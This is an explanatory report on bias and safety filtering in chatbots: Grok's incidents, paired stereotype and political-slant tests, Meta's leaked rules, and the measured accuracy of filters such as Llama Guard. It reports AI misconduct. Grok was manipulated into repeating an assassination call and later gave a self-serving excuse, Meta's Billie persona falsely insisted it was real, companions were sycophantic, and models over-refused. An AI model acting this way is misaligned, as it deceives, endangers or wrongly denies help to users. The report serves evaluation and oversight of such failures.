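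These scores measure something different from the July incident, because a model can lose points for failing to challenge a prejudiced question even if it would never praise Hitler on its own. The ADL also counted anti-Zionist content, and people disagree about when that is antisemitic. But a 59-point gap is too large for that disagreement to explain, and it suggests that Grok remained much less likely than Claude to challenge prejudiced questions.

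In July 2026, the ADL found in further research that every leading chatbot it tested was worse at rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*. A company that checks replies mainly in English can easily miss this difference.

### Grok's later incidents

In March 2026, X users began asking Grok for unrestrained, "vulgar" comments. Grok produced posts that mocked football disasters and falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 crush at Hillsborough stadium, which killed 97 people. The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible", according to Sky Sports. X opened an investigation and, Sports Illustrated reported, took posts down after Liverpool and Manchester United complained.

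The users had openly asked Grok to be offensive, which makes them partly responsible. But Grok could have sworn at both clubs without falsely blaming the victims' fellow supporters for the deaths. xAI's check before posting either didn't cover this kind of abuse or didn't detect it.

Another incident, in August 2026, closely resembled Tay's parroting. Users found they could get Grok to repeat any text from their X profiles. Grok then posted a baseless criminal accusation against Musk and a call for his assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). The trick required no hostile training data or faulty instruction from xAI.

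Grok later blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). In a prompt injection, a model treats text it should only read as an instruction. The label may be misleading here, since users had simply asked Grok to repeat the words. The explanation also came from the model that had posted the accusation, so it cannot replace an investigation by xAI. A check on the finished reply would not have depended on where the text came from, and an explicit call to assassinate someone should be among the easiest things to catch.

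## Experiments that compare replies to find stereotypes and political slant

Some bias is obvious in a single reply, such as Grok's praise for Hitler. Most stereotypes and political slant show up only across many replies, so researchers look for them with paired tests. They send a chatbot the same request twice with one feature changed, such as the user's name or the companion's gender, and compare many pairs of replies.

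### How a paired test works

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot for a story about someone starting a new job, 1,000 times as Ashley and 1,000 times as Brian, and pairs up the replies. Every story is about a nurse or an engineer, and nobody could object to any one of them. These are the (invented) results:

| Ashley's story | Brian's story | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Engineer | 360 |
| Engineer | Nurse | 160 |
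| Same job as Brian's | Same job as Ashley's | 480 |

Not all of the 360 pairs that fit the stereotype are evidence of bias, because a chat model's replies vary even when the request stays the same. If the model picked each job half the time regardless of who asked, about 250 pairs would fit the stereotype by chance and about 250 would reverse it. Subtracting the reversed pairs from those that fit corrects for chance and leaves 200 pairs here, or 20%.

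The researcher also needs enough pairs to distinguish an effect of the name from chance. If the name had no effect, each of the 520 pairs with different jobs would be equally likely to be stereotyped or reversed, and a split as uneven as 360 to 160 would almost never happen. With only ten pairs, four might be stereotyped and two reversed, but a split at least that uneven among six pairs would happen by chance 69% of the time.

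### OpenAI's test of users' names

ChatGPT can learn a user's name from its memory feature or from a profile the user writes. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues tested whether the name changed the replies of six older OpenAI models. They took about 1.1 million opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the users had different names. They used only opening messages because a different first reply could have led the user to write something else next.

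GPT-4o judged the pairs. When the researchers told it which reply had gone to a woman and which to a man, it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the labels. They therefore hid the labels and asked whether the replies would form a harmful stereotype if the first had gone to a woman and the second to a man, if it were the other way round, or in neither case. They then subtracted the pairs that reversed a stereotype from the pairs that matched one, as in the example above.

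Across random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended requests such as "write a story". GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on stories, while the others stayed below 1% on every type of task. Replies to men and women did not differ significantly in accuracy or clarity.

They also looked for differences that were not necessarily harmful. In 52.7% of pairs of stories by GPT-4o-mini, the judge picked the one written for the female name as having more female pronouns for the main character, where 50% would mean no difference. Stories for women were also slightly more emotional, and stories for men were slightly darker. Ashley may want a heroine, and a single heroine does no harm. Giving women gentler stories by default is harder to defend, because a user who would have preferred a darker one never sees it.

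To test whether an AI judge can score bias, Eloundou and colleagues had people rate 50 pairs of replies for gender stereotypes and ran similar checks for race. The judge's gender ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. For stereotypes about Hispanic users, the correlation was only 0.34. It was also weak (0.48) for which reply used simpler language, so the small differences in style are less certain than the gender result. Large models from Meta and Anthropic matched people's gender ratings about as well as GPT-4o did, which makes it unlikely that OpenAI's judge was just lenient toward OpenAI's models.

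The researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred replies, and found that it made harmful gender stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times less common. Before this stage, GPT-4o-mini answered the question "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants for a user named Melissa and one about genetic algorithms for a user named Anthony. Afterwards, it told both that the answer was 11.

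Newer models have not clearly improved on this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a repeat of the test with more than 600 requests, such as "Write a fairytale", chosen because they had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101, compared with 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.0093 for GPT-5.2 Instant, but the differences could be due to chance. OpenAI divides the score by ten because the requests are about ten times as hard as normal use, so GPT-5.5 Instant's net rate on the hard requests was about 10%.

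These rates may be too low for companion chatbots, which are designed to use information about the user. In one version of the 2024 test, the system prompt included a statement that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. GPT-4o-mini's stereotype rates were about twice as high in the other version, where the user's name came from memory. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that stored details about a user changed models' answers on tests of emotional understanding in ways that favoured privileged users. The questions were about other people in hypothetical situations, so the user's background should not have affected the answers.

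A name is only one clue to who someone is. Men and women may also raise different subjects and write in different styles, and a test that changes only the name cannot detect bias triggered by those differences.

### Husbands, wives, boyfriends and girlfriends

A paired test can also change the companion's gender. In *AI Will Always Love You*, Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) gave five of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models system prompts such as "Adopt the identity of my husband". Some prompts also stated the user's role, such as wife. In three experiments about abusive and controlling relationships, the researchers compared the replies with those of the same models without a persona.

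In the first experiment, the model had to assign words such as "powerful" and "timid" to one of two names, such as Eric and Dianne. The bias score is the share of Dianne's words that are submissive plus the share of Eric's words that are dominant, minus 1. If both shares were three-quarters, the score would be 0.5, and if both were half, it would be 0. Larger models generally had higher scores. Female personas made the largest Llama 3 model more biased on words about abuse but less biased on words about submissiveness.

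In the second experiment, Grogan and colleagues presented the companion with situations such as "I became upset with you because dinner was not ready" and asked for its emotion. Overall, they found no significant evidence that personas made the models choose more stereotyped emotions. But when the largest Llama 3 model picked emotions from a list, male companions reacted to abuse with anger more often than female ones, which more often chose distress.

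When that model could answer freely, it named anger most often both as the husband and without a persona. As the other companions, including the boyfriend, it used words such as "hurt" and "fear" more often. It is therefore unclear whether playing a man makes the model name anger more often or playing most other partners makes it name anger less often.

The third experiment measured sycophancy by asking the companion whether a situation was abusive or controlling, sometimes after the user had suggested the right or wrong answer. If a model without a persona is right 90% of the time after a correct hint and 80% after a wrong one, and one with a boyfriend persona is right 90% and 70% of the time, the second gap is twice as large, which gives a score of 1. A score of 0 would mean that the persona didn't change the gap.

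The researchers had expected female companions to be swayed more easily, but in the Llama 3 models male companions were swayed most, especially about controlling behaviour, and female companions least. The Llama 2 models showed the opposite pattern and often resisted the user's suggestion. The scores can also exaggerate how much a companion was swayed. If the model without a persona had a gap of only 2 points, a companion with a gap of 12 would score 5, even though the hints changed few of its answers.

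The experiments are better evidence that a persona can change a model's judgments than of how a particular companion app behaves. The researchers usually repeated each prompt only about three times, used old models, and did not test long conversations. But the results show why developers need to measure bias in each persona. A developer who assumed that only girlfriend personas were too submissive would have corrected the wrong companions. Counting stereotyped characters in an app's menus, as researchers did with Replika and its rivals, would not have revealed which companions were too submissive.

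### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political slant

In late 2025, while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI", OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias that measured different things. Fortune (2025) covered Anthropic's testing in the context of that campaign.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. A version of GPT-5 scored each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults:

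- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political anger
- giving political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Bias was rare in replies to neutral questions and moderate in replies to emotionally charged ones. Angry liberal questions distorted the replies more than angry conservative ones did.

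OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed political bias. This figure is low partly because few people ask about politics. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, it would still mean up to about 260,000 biased replies a day.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests from opposing political sides. A model might have to argue for Democratic healthcare policy in one request and Republican policy in the other. If it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, the pair fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 1,350 pairs from each of six models.

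| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The top four models' scores are too close to rank. GPT-5 may have been at a disadvantage, because Anthropic tested it without a system prompt but gave Claude its usual one, which includes instructions to be balanced. But Gemini had the highest score, also without a system prompt. The measure is also narrow, since Grok 4 scored well only four months after an earlier Grok model had praised Hitler.

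Anthropic's use of its own model as judge is less worrying than it sounds. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associated their own names with good words, and that telling them to be neutral barely reduced this. But Anthropic's judge put two competitors slightly ahead of Claude, and GPT-5 agreed with the judge on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human raters in a similar test.

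AI judges can agree and still be wrong, and their standards can differ. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the judges disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies even though one of them sounded neutral and helpful but did not do what the user asked.

### What independent tests found in 2026

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied Anthropic's method to 11 models in 16 languages. The main AI judge marked 14.5% of 12,318 pairs as uneven. Across three judges from different companies, the share ranged from about 3% to 14%. All three identified the same weak topics (gender, immigration and climate change) and the same favoured side. AI judges are therefore more useful for comparing topics or models than for measuring how much bias there is.

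For all 11 models, when a pair was uneven, the better reply usually argued for the position named in the request, such as gender or environmental policies. A separate test measured where each model's "neutral" texts fell between its own arguments for and against. The language the request was written in explained about five times as much of the consistent variation as the choice of model. The exact wording mattered more than either, so a test that asks about each issue only once can easily mislead.

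*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) treats a reply as neutral if both political sides approve of it about equally. In 208,152 ratings from 7,434 participants, liberals approved of the models' ordinary replies more than conservatives did, except for Grok's replies, which leaned different ways on different issues.

The Decoder reports that most of the six models in a Washington Post test also leaned left, including two marketed as conservative, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-wing arguments in 80% of its replies. The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for balance, though Gemini had the same limit.

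Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a comparison of about 148,000 chatbot texts on 107 Swedish issues with the positions of Swedish parties. Five models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, and only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. These results differ from the American ones but do not contradict them, because the studies used different tasks and a view that counts as left-wing in the United States can be mainstream in Sweden.

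Most of these tests use single requests, but a chatbot's willingness to discuss politics can change during a conversation. When Grok 3 discussed abortion with a simulated "strongly liberal" user in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), it answered the question in 2 of 50 first replies and 28 of 50 third replies.

### When the facts favour one side

Paired tests of political slant assume that both sides of a question deserve equally good replies. This is reasonable when the answer depends partly on values, as with whether to raise fuel taxes, but not when the question is factual, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. A chatbot that wrote equally confident essays on both sides of the climate question would pass the test even though one of the essays was wrong.

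Some replies that seem slanted may therefore be accurate. Amayuelas and colleagues found that models hedged more when arguing against a position than for it. Hedging is appropriate if the argument relies on a false claim, but unfair if the argument merely opposes a policy. Equal approval from both parties' voters is also a flawed measure of neutrality, because if one party's voters believe a falsehood, a correct reply will please the other party more.

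Anthropic's guidelines call for accuracy on every topic and for several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. This rule is sensible, but people disagree about where consensus exists. Test-makers could apply it by scoring factual claims for accuracy and only the remaining arguments for balance.

### Companions with political opinions

A user may not want balance. Someone who creates a socialist pirate for fun would be disappointed if the pirate presented the best case for private shipping. OpenAI's test would count the pirate's opinions as bias, because it penalises a chatbot for presenting political views as its own. That standard suits a general assistant better than a character created for entertainment. Anthropic allows for this by letting businesses that build on Claude give it other views, within its usage rules.

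Opinions that a user chooses for a companion are part of the fiction, but opinions that drift toward the user's own are more troubling, because the user may mistake the agreement for independent support. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that ordinary tests of political slant partly measure how a model adapts to the person it seems to be talking to. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), reversing a preference stored in the user's profile made 94.8% of replies switch to the opposite side. That part of the study used requests likely to elicit sycophancy, so the rate in ordinary conversation is probably much lower.

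A test using real accounts found a much smaller effect. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American users asked ChatGPT the same questions just before the midterm elections, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating the questions showed how much answers varied by chance. With memory on, answers moved very slightly toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations.

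ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised. Researchers in Denmark found that popular chatbots did favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

A better test for companions would keep the character's politics fixed and vary the user's. If a socialist pirate character praises private shipping whenever the user is conservative, the problem is sycophancy, and making the character more neutral would not fix it.

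### Corrections that cause needless refusals

Developers can reduce slant without retraining a model. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall and two coauthors made many models more neutral by slightly changing the prompt, and that more users trusted the new answers. To reduce slant, Anthropic uses both its system prompt and character training, which rewards replies for traits such as not sounding identifiably liberal or conservative. It says the system prompt can make a substantial difference but gives no figures.

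Caution can also make a chatbot less useful without making it fairer. Eloundou and colleagues point out that a chatbot that never replies has no name bias. In the companion experiments, Llama 2 models refused far more often than Llama 3 models, and one left unanswered almost 90% of the sycophancy experiment's questions about abuse. Adding a persona usually increased refusals. When asked how they felt about abuse, female companions in Llama 2 refused most often. Grogan and colleagues suggest this may be an overcorrection that prevents a female character from expressing anger and does little for safety.

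Refusals can be politically one-sided too. In the test by Amayuelas and colleagues, models refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one. Three models accounted for most of this difference. But four models that almost never refused were still less even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, so the slant would remain even without refusals.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise of only one scenario in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. A user who saw only that reply might take the rejection for reasonable caution.

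Some developers now test for needless refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, adds fewer judgmental caveats, and handles harmful requests more safely. The remaining refusals could still fall mostly on one group of users, so developers would also need to count refusals in matched pairs.

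## Meta's chatbots: the written rules and the filters that apply them

Counting refusals and slanted replies across matched pairs can help a developer improve its next model, but it doesn't stop the current one from insulting someone. To prevent that, a company needs written rules about what its chatbot may say and filters that apply them to each message. Outsiders know an unusual amount about the rules and filters at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's researchers published how an early chatbot's filters worked, and in 2025 the news agency Reuters obtained the internal rules for the company's newer chatbots.

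### BlenderBot 3

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. It was a research chatbot for open-ended conversation that could search the web and store notes about the user. Only adults in the United States could use it, and they first had to acknowledge that it was for research and entertainment and might make untrue or offensive statements.

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes several layers of protection. A safety classifier, trained on three collections of toxic or hostile messages, labelled each draft reply as safe or unsafe, taking the conversation into account. A keyword list provided a second check. If either flagged the draft, the program discarded it and changed the subject. It also changed the subject when the user's message looked unsafe, to keep the chatbot out of difficult conversations. It gave prewritten answers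 to messages about self-harm or medical topics such as COVID-19.

Changing the subject can seem callous. If a user writes that a colleague called her a slur, the word might trigger a filter that makes the chatbot ask about her favourite film. In early data on 9,197 messages from the largest version of BlenderBot 3, users marked 1.15% as off-topic or ignoring what they had said, and 0.16% as rude or inappropriate. Shuster and colleagues do not report how many of the off-topic replies the filters caused, but Meta acknowledged that avoiding sensitive topics could produce such replies.

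Users made these reports with a thumbs-down button and a menu of reasons, and the chatbot then apologised. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) gives later figures, based on feedback from a quarter of participants on 260,000 messages. Users flagged 0.11% as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic.

That 0.11% is about 290 messages, and a few bad replies were enough to make the news. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that BlenderBot 3 had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and given uncertain answers about whether Joe Biden was president. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, said the offensive replies were painful to see but that public trials were necessary to build better systems.

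The published rates probably understate the problem, because users rarely report prejudices they share or falsehoods they believe. The menu also combined "nonsensical" and "incorrect" in one option, so there is no separate rate for falsehoods. In another test, paid raters judged 2.1% of the largest version's replies factually incorrect. But they called fewer than half of them knowledgeable, so many replies probably made no factual claims.

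Meta wanted to retrain the chatbot on users' conversations and feedback, which could have repeated Microsoft's trouble with Tay. It planned to retrain in batches, so a user's abuse would not change the model immediately. The researchers also tested ways to recognise users they called trolls, who deliberately send toxic messages or give misleading feedback. On a test set in which half the users were trolls, ordinary training gave an error rate of 31%. The best method, which assessed each message together with the same user's other messages, cut the rate to 12%. Removing exactly the trolls would have cut it to 8%.

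Users eventually shared more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback, according to ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. The technical report of the same name (2023) acknowledges that problems remained in the retrained version, BlenderBot 3x, although human raters preferred it.

### The rules that Reuters obtained

By 2025, Meta offered an assistant, Meta AI, and thousands of chatbot characters on its social networks. On August 14, 2025, Reuters revealed the internal rules for them in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. Employees and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. According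 to the document, an acceptable reply was not necessarily an ideal one.

The full article, carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, describes rules that banned hate speech but allowed Meta AI to write statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race. One example listed as acceptable was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

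The rules also allowed false content if the chatbot stated that it was untrue. Meta AI could write an article alleging that a living member of the British royal family had chlamydia, a claim the document called "verifiably false", as long as it added a disclaimer. The disclaimer may protect the person who asked for the article, but it does little for the royal, because anyone can copy the article without it.

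The rules restricted how chatbots worded advice more than whether it was accurate. Chatbots could not give definitive medical advice with phrases such as "I recommend". But *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that they could tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals. The rules document described this statement as obviously incorrect but permitted it because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate".

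Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and role-play romantically with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said those passages were erroneous and contradicted company policy, and acknowledged that Meta had enforced that policy inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, including those that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults. It declined to comment on the examples about race and the British royal, or to provide the updated document.

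Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would permit the passage on race. She distinguished between a platform letting a user post troubling content and the platform producing it itself. She said the law had not settled the matter, but that morally, ethically and technically it was "clearly a different question".

The user does ask for the essay, perhaps to give a novel a convincing villain or to practise rebutting racists. Such a purpose could justify some offensive writing, but the reported example did not require one. The distinction is also less clear for user-made characters like those on Character.AI.

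Willison found the document grim but regretted that such rulebooks are confidential, since they are among the best evidence of how companies expect chatbots to behave. A rulebook can show whether a bad reply broke a rule or followed one, and a better filter would help only if the reply broke a rule.

### Big sis Billie

One of Meta's characters caused serious trouble without breaking any of the document's rules about honesty. In 2023 Meta released Billie, an older-sister character that used the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner. Meta deleted that version within a year but kept a variant, Big sis Billie, on Facebook Messenger. Users create most of the characters on Meta's platforms, but Meta made this one itself.

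In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, began exchanging messages with Billie. A stroke had left him with lasting difficulties, and he had recently become confused and got lost in his own neighbourhood. Horwitz read the transcript, which is only about a thousand words long, and found that Wongbandue never asked for romantic role-play. Billie turned the conversation romantic, told him it had feelings for him and suggested meeting.

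Wongbandue repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it replied. When he asked where it lived, it gave him an address in New York and a door code. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going. He fell while hurrying to catch a train, injured his head and neck, and died on March 28.

A notice at the top of the chat stated that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under Billie's name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared next to its picture.

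Wongbandue's daughter, Julie, thinks that learning Billie was software would probably have deterred him. The transcript can't confirm this, but the order of the messages supports her, since he asked for the address only after Billie had claimed to be real.

The leaked rules did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them. A contractor following the rules therefore had no honesty rule to cite against Billie's answer. Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it allowed such claims. Four months after the death, Billie and other characters were still telling a Reuters reporter that they were real, and Billie suggested a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

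Two people familiar with the discussions told Horwitz that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. A rule against claiming to be human would not have made most chats much less fun, since a character can be flirtatious or funny without claiming to be a real person with a flat in New York.

Meta has since added protections for teenagers. In July 2026 it announced that it would alert parents when a teenager's chats with its AI suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). In October it began letting parents see the topics their children raise in the Meta AI app, though not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). These measures could help a family notice that a child is in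 danger. They do not apply to adults such as Wongbandue, and a list of topics would not reveal that a chatbot had claimed to be human.

### Turning a rule into a filter

A company can first apply its rules in training, by rewarding replies that follow them, including refusals of forbidden requests. OpenAI also trains its main reasoning models on the policies themselves, so that they can reason about what is safe before replying (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). But training only makes bad replies less likely, so companies add checks outside the model.

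A filter can check the user's message before the model answers, or check the reply before the user sees it. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports that in internal tests, checking users' messages prevented more violations but also caused more refusals. On a companion app, those refusals could affect people who need an answer. For example, a filter might flag "I keep thinking about hurting myself" because of its subject, even though the model would have replied kindly and given a crisis line. Checking only the reply would let that answer through.

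When a filter flags something, the program can block it, show a prewritten message, or have the model write another draft. It can also send the conversation to a person, who can read the context but may not do so until after the user has read the reply.

Meta's researchers developed a method called Director that intervenes earlier, while the model is writing. At each step, Director combines the language model's probability for the next token with a classifier's estimate of whether that token would be acceptable. In an invented example, the language model gives an insult a probability of 0.3 and a harmless word 0.2, while the classifier scores them 0.01 and 0.9. Multiplying gives 0.003 for the insult and 0.18 for the harmless word, so the insult becomes very unlikely. The user gets a reply to what they wrote, without a sudden change of subject.

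### How Llama Guard labels a message

Meta's Llama Guard is a safety classifier that other developers can download. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built the first version by fine-tuning a small language model on part of a set of 13,997 messages and replies that Meta's safety testers had labelled. The classifier receives the rules, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the rules that the message breaks. A developer can use the probability it gives to "unsafe" as a score and choose how high that score must be before the program blocks a message.

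In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The classifier should label the question safe and the reply unsafe. Older moderation tools did not treat labeling questions and labeling replies as separate tasks.

Under the 2023 rules, if a user expressed an intention to self-harm, any reply without links to health resources counted as a violation, even if it was entirely supportive. A rule this strict is easy to apply consistently, but it puts a companion that replies "I'm so glad you told me" in the same category as one that encourages self-harm.

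Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, covers 14 categories, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives their full wording. Several are stricter than the internal standards that Reuters obtained four months later.

| Statement | Meta's internal standards | Llama Guard 4's default rules |
|---|---|---|
| One race is less intelligent than another | Acceptable under an exception | Forbidden as hate |
| A named royal has a disease, when this is false | Acceptable with a disclaimer | Forbidden as defamation, with no stated exception for disclaimers |
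| Quartz crystals are the usual treatment for cancer | Acceptable | Probably forbidden as medical advice |
| "I am a real person" | No restriction | No category |

Llama Guard is a tool for outside developers, so its rules need not match those for Meta's own chatbots. But the table shows that Meta had already written stricter rules on race and defamation. It also shows that Llama Guard's default settings would not have flagged Billie's claim to be real.

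### Published accuracy

Most filters are measured by recall, the share of violations they catch, and precision, the share of their flags that are correct. Inan and colleagues used a score that combines the two across all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The first Llama Guard scored 0.953 on replies in its own test set but only 0.626 on ToxicChat, a public set of messages that people sent to a chatbot. Older tools from OpenAI and Google scored lower on ToxicChat, at 0.588 and 0.532.

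The high score came from a test that used the same labellers and rules as the training data. About half of Meta's labelled messages broke a rule, far more than in ordinary chat, and high precision is easier to achieve when violations are common. The ToxicChat score is therefore a better guide to how the filter would perform in a new setting.

Meta reports that its Llama Guard 4 filter caught 69% of violations in English replies and wrongly flagged 11% of acceptable ones. These figures are averages across 13 categories, so the filter may do much better on some rules than on others.

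Developers give OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, a written policy along with the text to check, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. A traditional classifier is not given the written policy and has to learn it from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts its model with filters such as Llama Guard, which have built-in definitions of what is unsafe. The guide slightly overstates the difference, because developers can also replace Llama Guard's categories. Inan and colleagues found that the first version of Llama Guard slightly outperformed OpenAI's own tool on OpenAI's test set when given a few examples of OpenAI's rules.

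OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under several policies at once. A single mistake on any policy made the whole answer wrong, so the score can be low even if the model judges most policies correctly. For example, a model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, independently, would get all ten right for only 48% of texts. On two public test sets, the larger model's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 82.9% and 79.3%.

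OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than its reasoning model, which is slow and expensive to run on everything. For some subjects, including self-harm, the company first uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant messages, then sends those to a reasoning model. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

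### A million messages

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that users and a chatbot exchange a million messages, of which 1,000 break the rules. That is 0.1%, close to the share of BlenderBot 3's replies that users flagged as inappropriate. A filter catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

- 95% of 1,000 is 950 correct flags, with 50 violations missed.
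- 1% of the other 999,000 messages is 9,990 false flags.

Of the 10,940 flags, only 8.7% are correct. The filter wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages, but there are 999 harmless messages for every violation. If violations were ten times as common, 49% of the same filter's flags would be correct.

The table repeats the calculation with Llama Guard 4's published rates.

| Filter | Violations caught | Harmless messages flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
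|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Llama Guard 4, English | 69% | 11% | 690 | 109,890 | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 430 | 29,970 | 1.4% |

The lower rows are rough, because test sets often include harmless messages that look suspicious, and such messages may be less common in ordinary chat. But the rows show why a company would be unwise to block everything a filter like this flags.

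False alarms are especially disruptive in long chats. The Character.AI sessions that Zhang and colleagues collected averaged about 100 messages, so a filter that checks both the user's and the chatbot's messages and has a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly interrupt the average session about once. A developer can raise the threshold for blocking, but the filter will then miss more violations.

Human review alone would not solve this. Reading the 10,940 flags at 30 seconds each would take about 91 hours. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, the same rates would produce about 28 million flags a day.

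A second automatic check helps much more. If a slower filter with the same error rates checked only the flagged messages, it would confirm about 900 of the 950 violations and clear all but about 100 of the false alarms. Roughly 90% of the remaining flags would be correct, but missed violations would rise from 50 to about 100. This assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same frightening word in a ghost story, the second check adds little.

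### Fiction and long conversations

Fiction is hard to filter because the same sentence can be acceptable in a story and harmful outside it. A plantation owner in a historical novel may say something that Llama Guard's hate rule forbids. Blocking such lines makes the novel less honest and leads to needless refusals. But a filter that allows everything in a story would also allow a user to request a racist character simply to hear the abuse. Distinguishing these cases requires information about what the user is doing, which the latest message may not contain.

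A long conversation can be harmful even when no single message is. "I'm proud of you" breaks no rule, but on Character.AI a psychiatrist character wrote it to a user who was about to stop taking an antidepressant. Under its standard instructions, Llama Guard 4 assesses only the last message. Developers can include earlier messages as context, but the filter still does not assess whether the conversation as a whole is becoming dangerous.

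*GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark of safety classifiers, found that they were more reliable on conversations than on single requests, perhaps because the extra context made violations clearer. But its test material was generated from written policies, so it may not resemble weeks of companionship in which a delusion gradually enters both the user's messages and the chatbot's. Deliberately disguised requests could also get past most of the classifiers, though less easily when the risk was severe.

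Checking one reply at a time also misses most stereotypes. Llama Guard's rules forbid content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes". That rule could catch a story about a lazy immigrant, but not a pattern that shows up only across many stories.

### Other languages

Llama Guard 4 caught 43% of violations in the seven other languages that Meta tested, compared with 69% in English. It also raised fewer false alarms in those languages, 3% against 11%, so part of the gap may come from applying the "unsafe" label less readily. A lower threshold could catch some of the missed violations, but it would also raise more false alarms.

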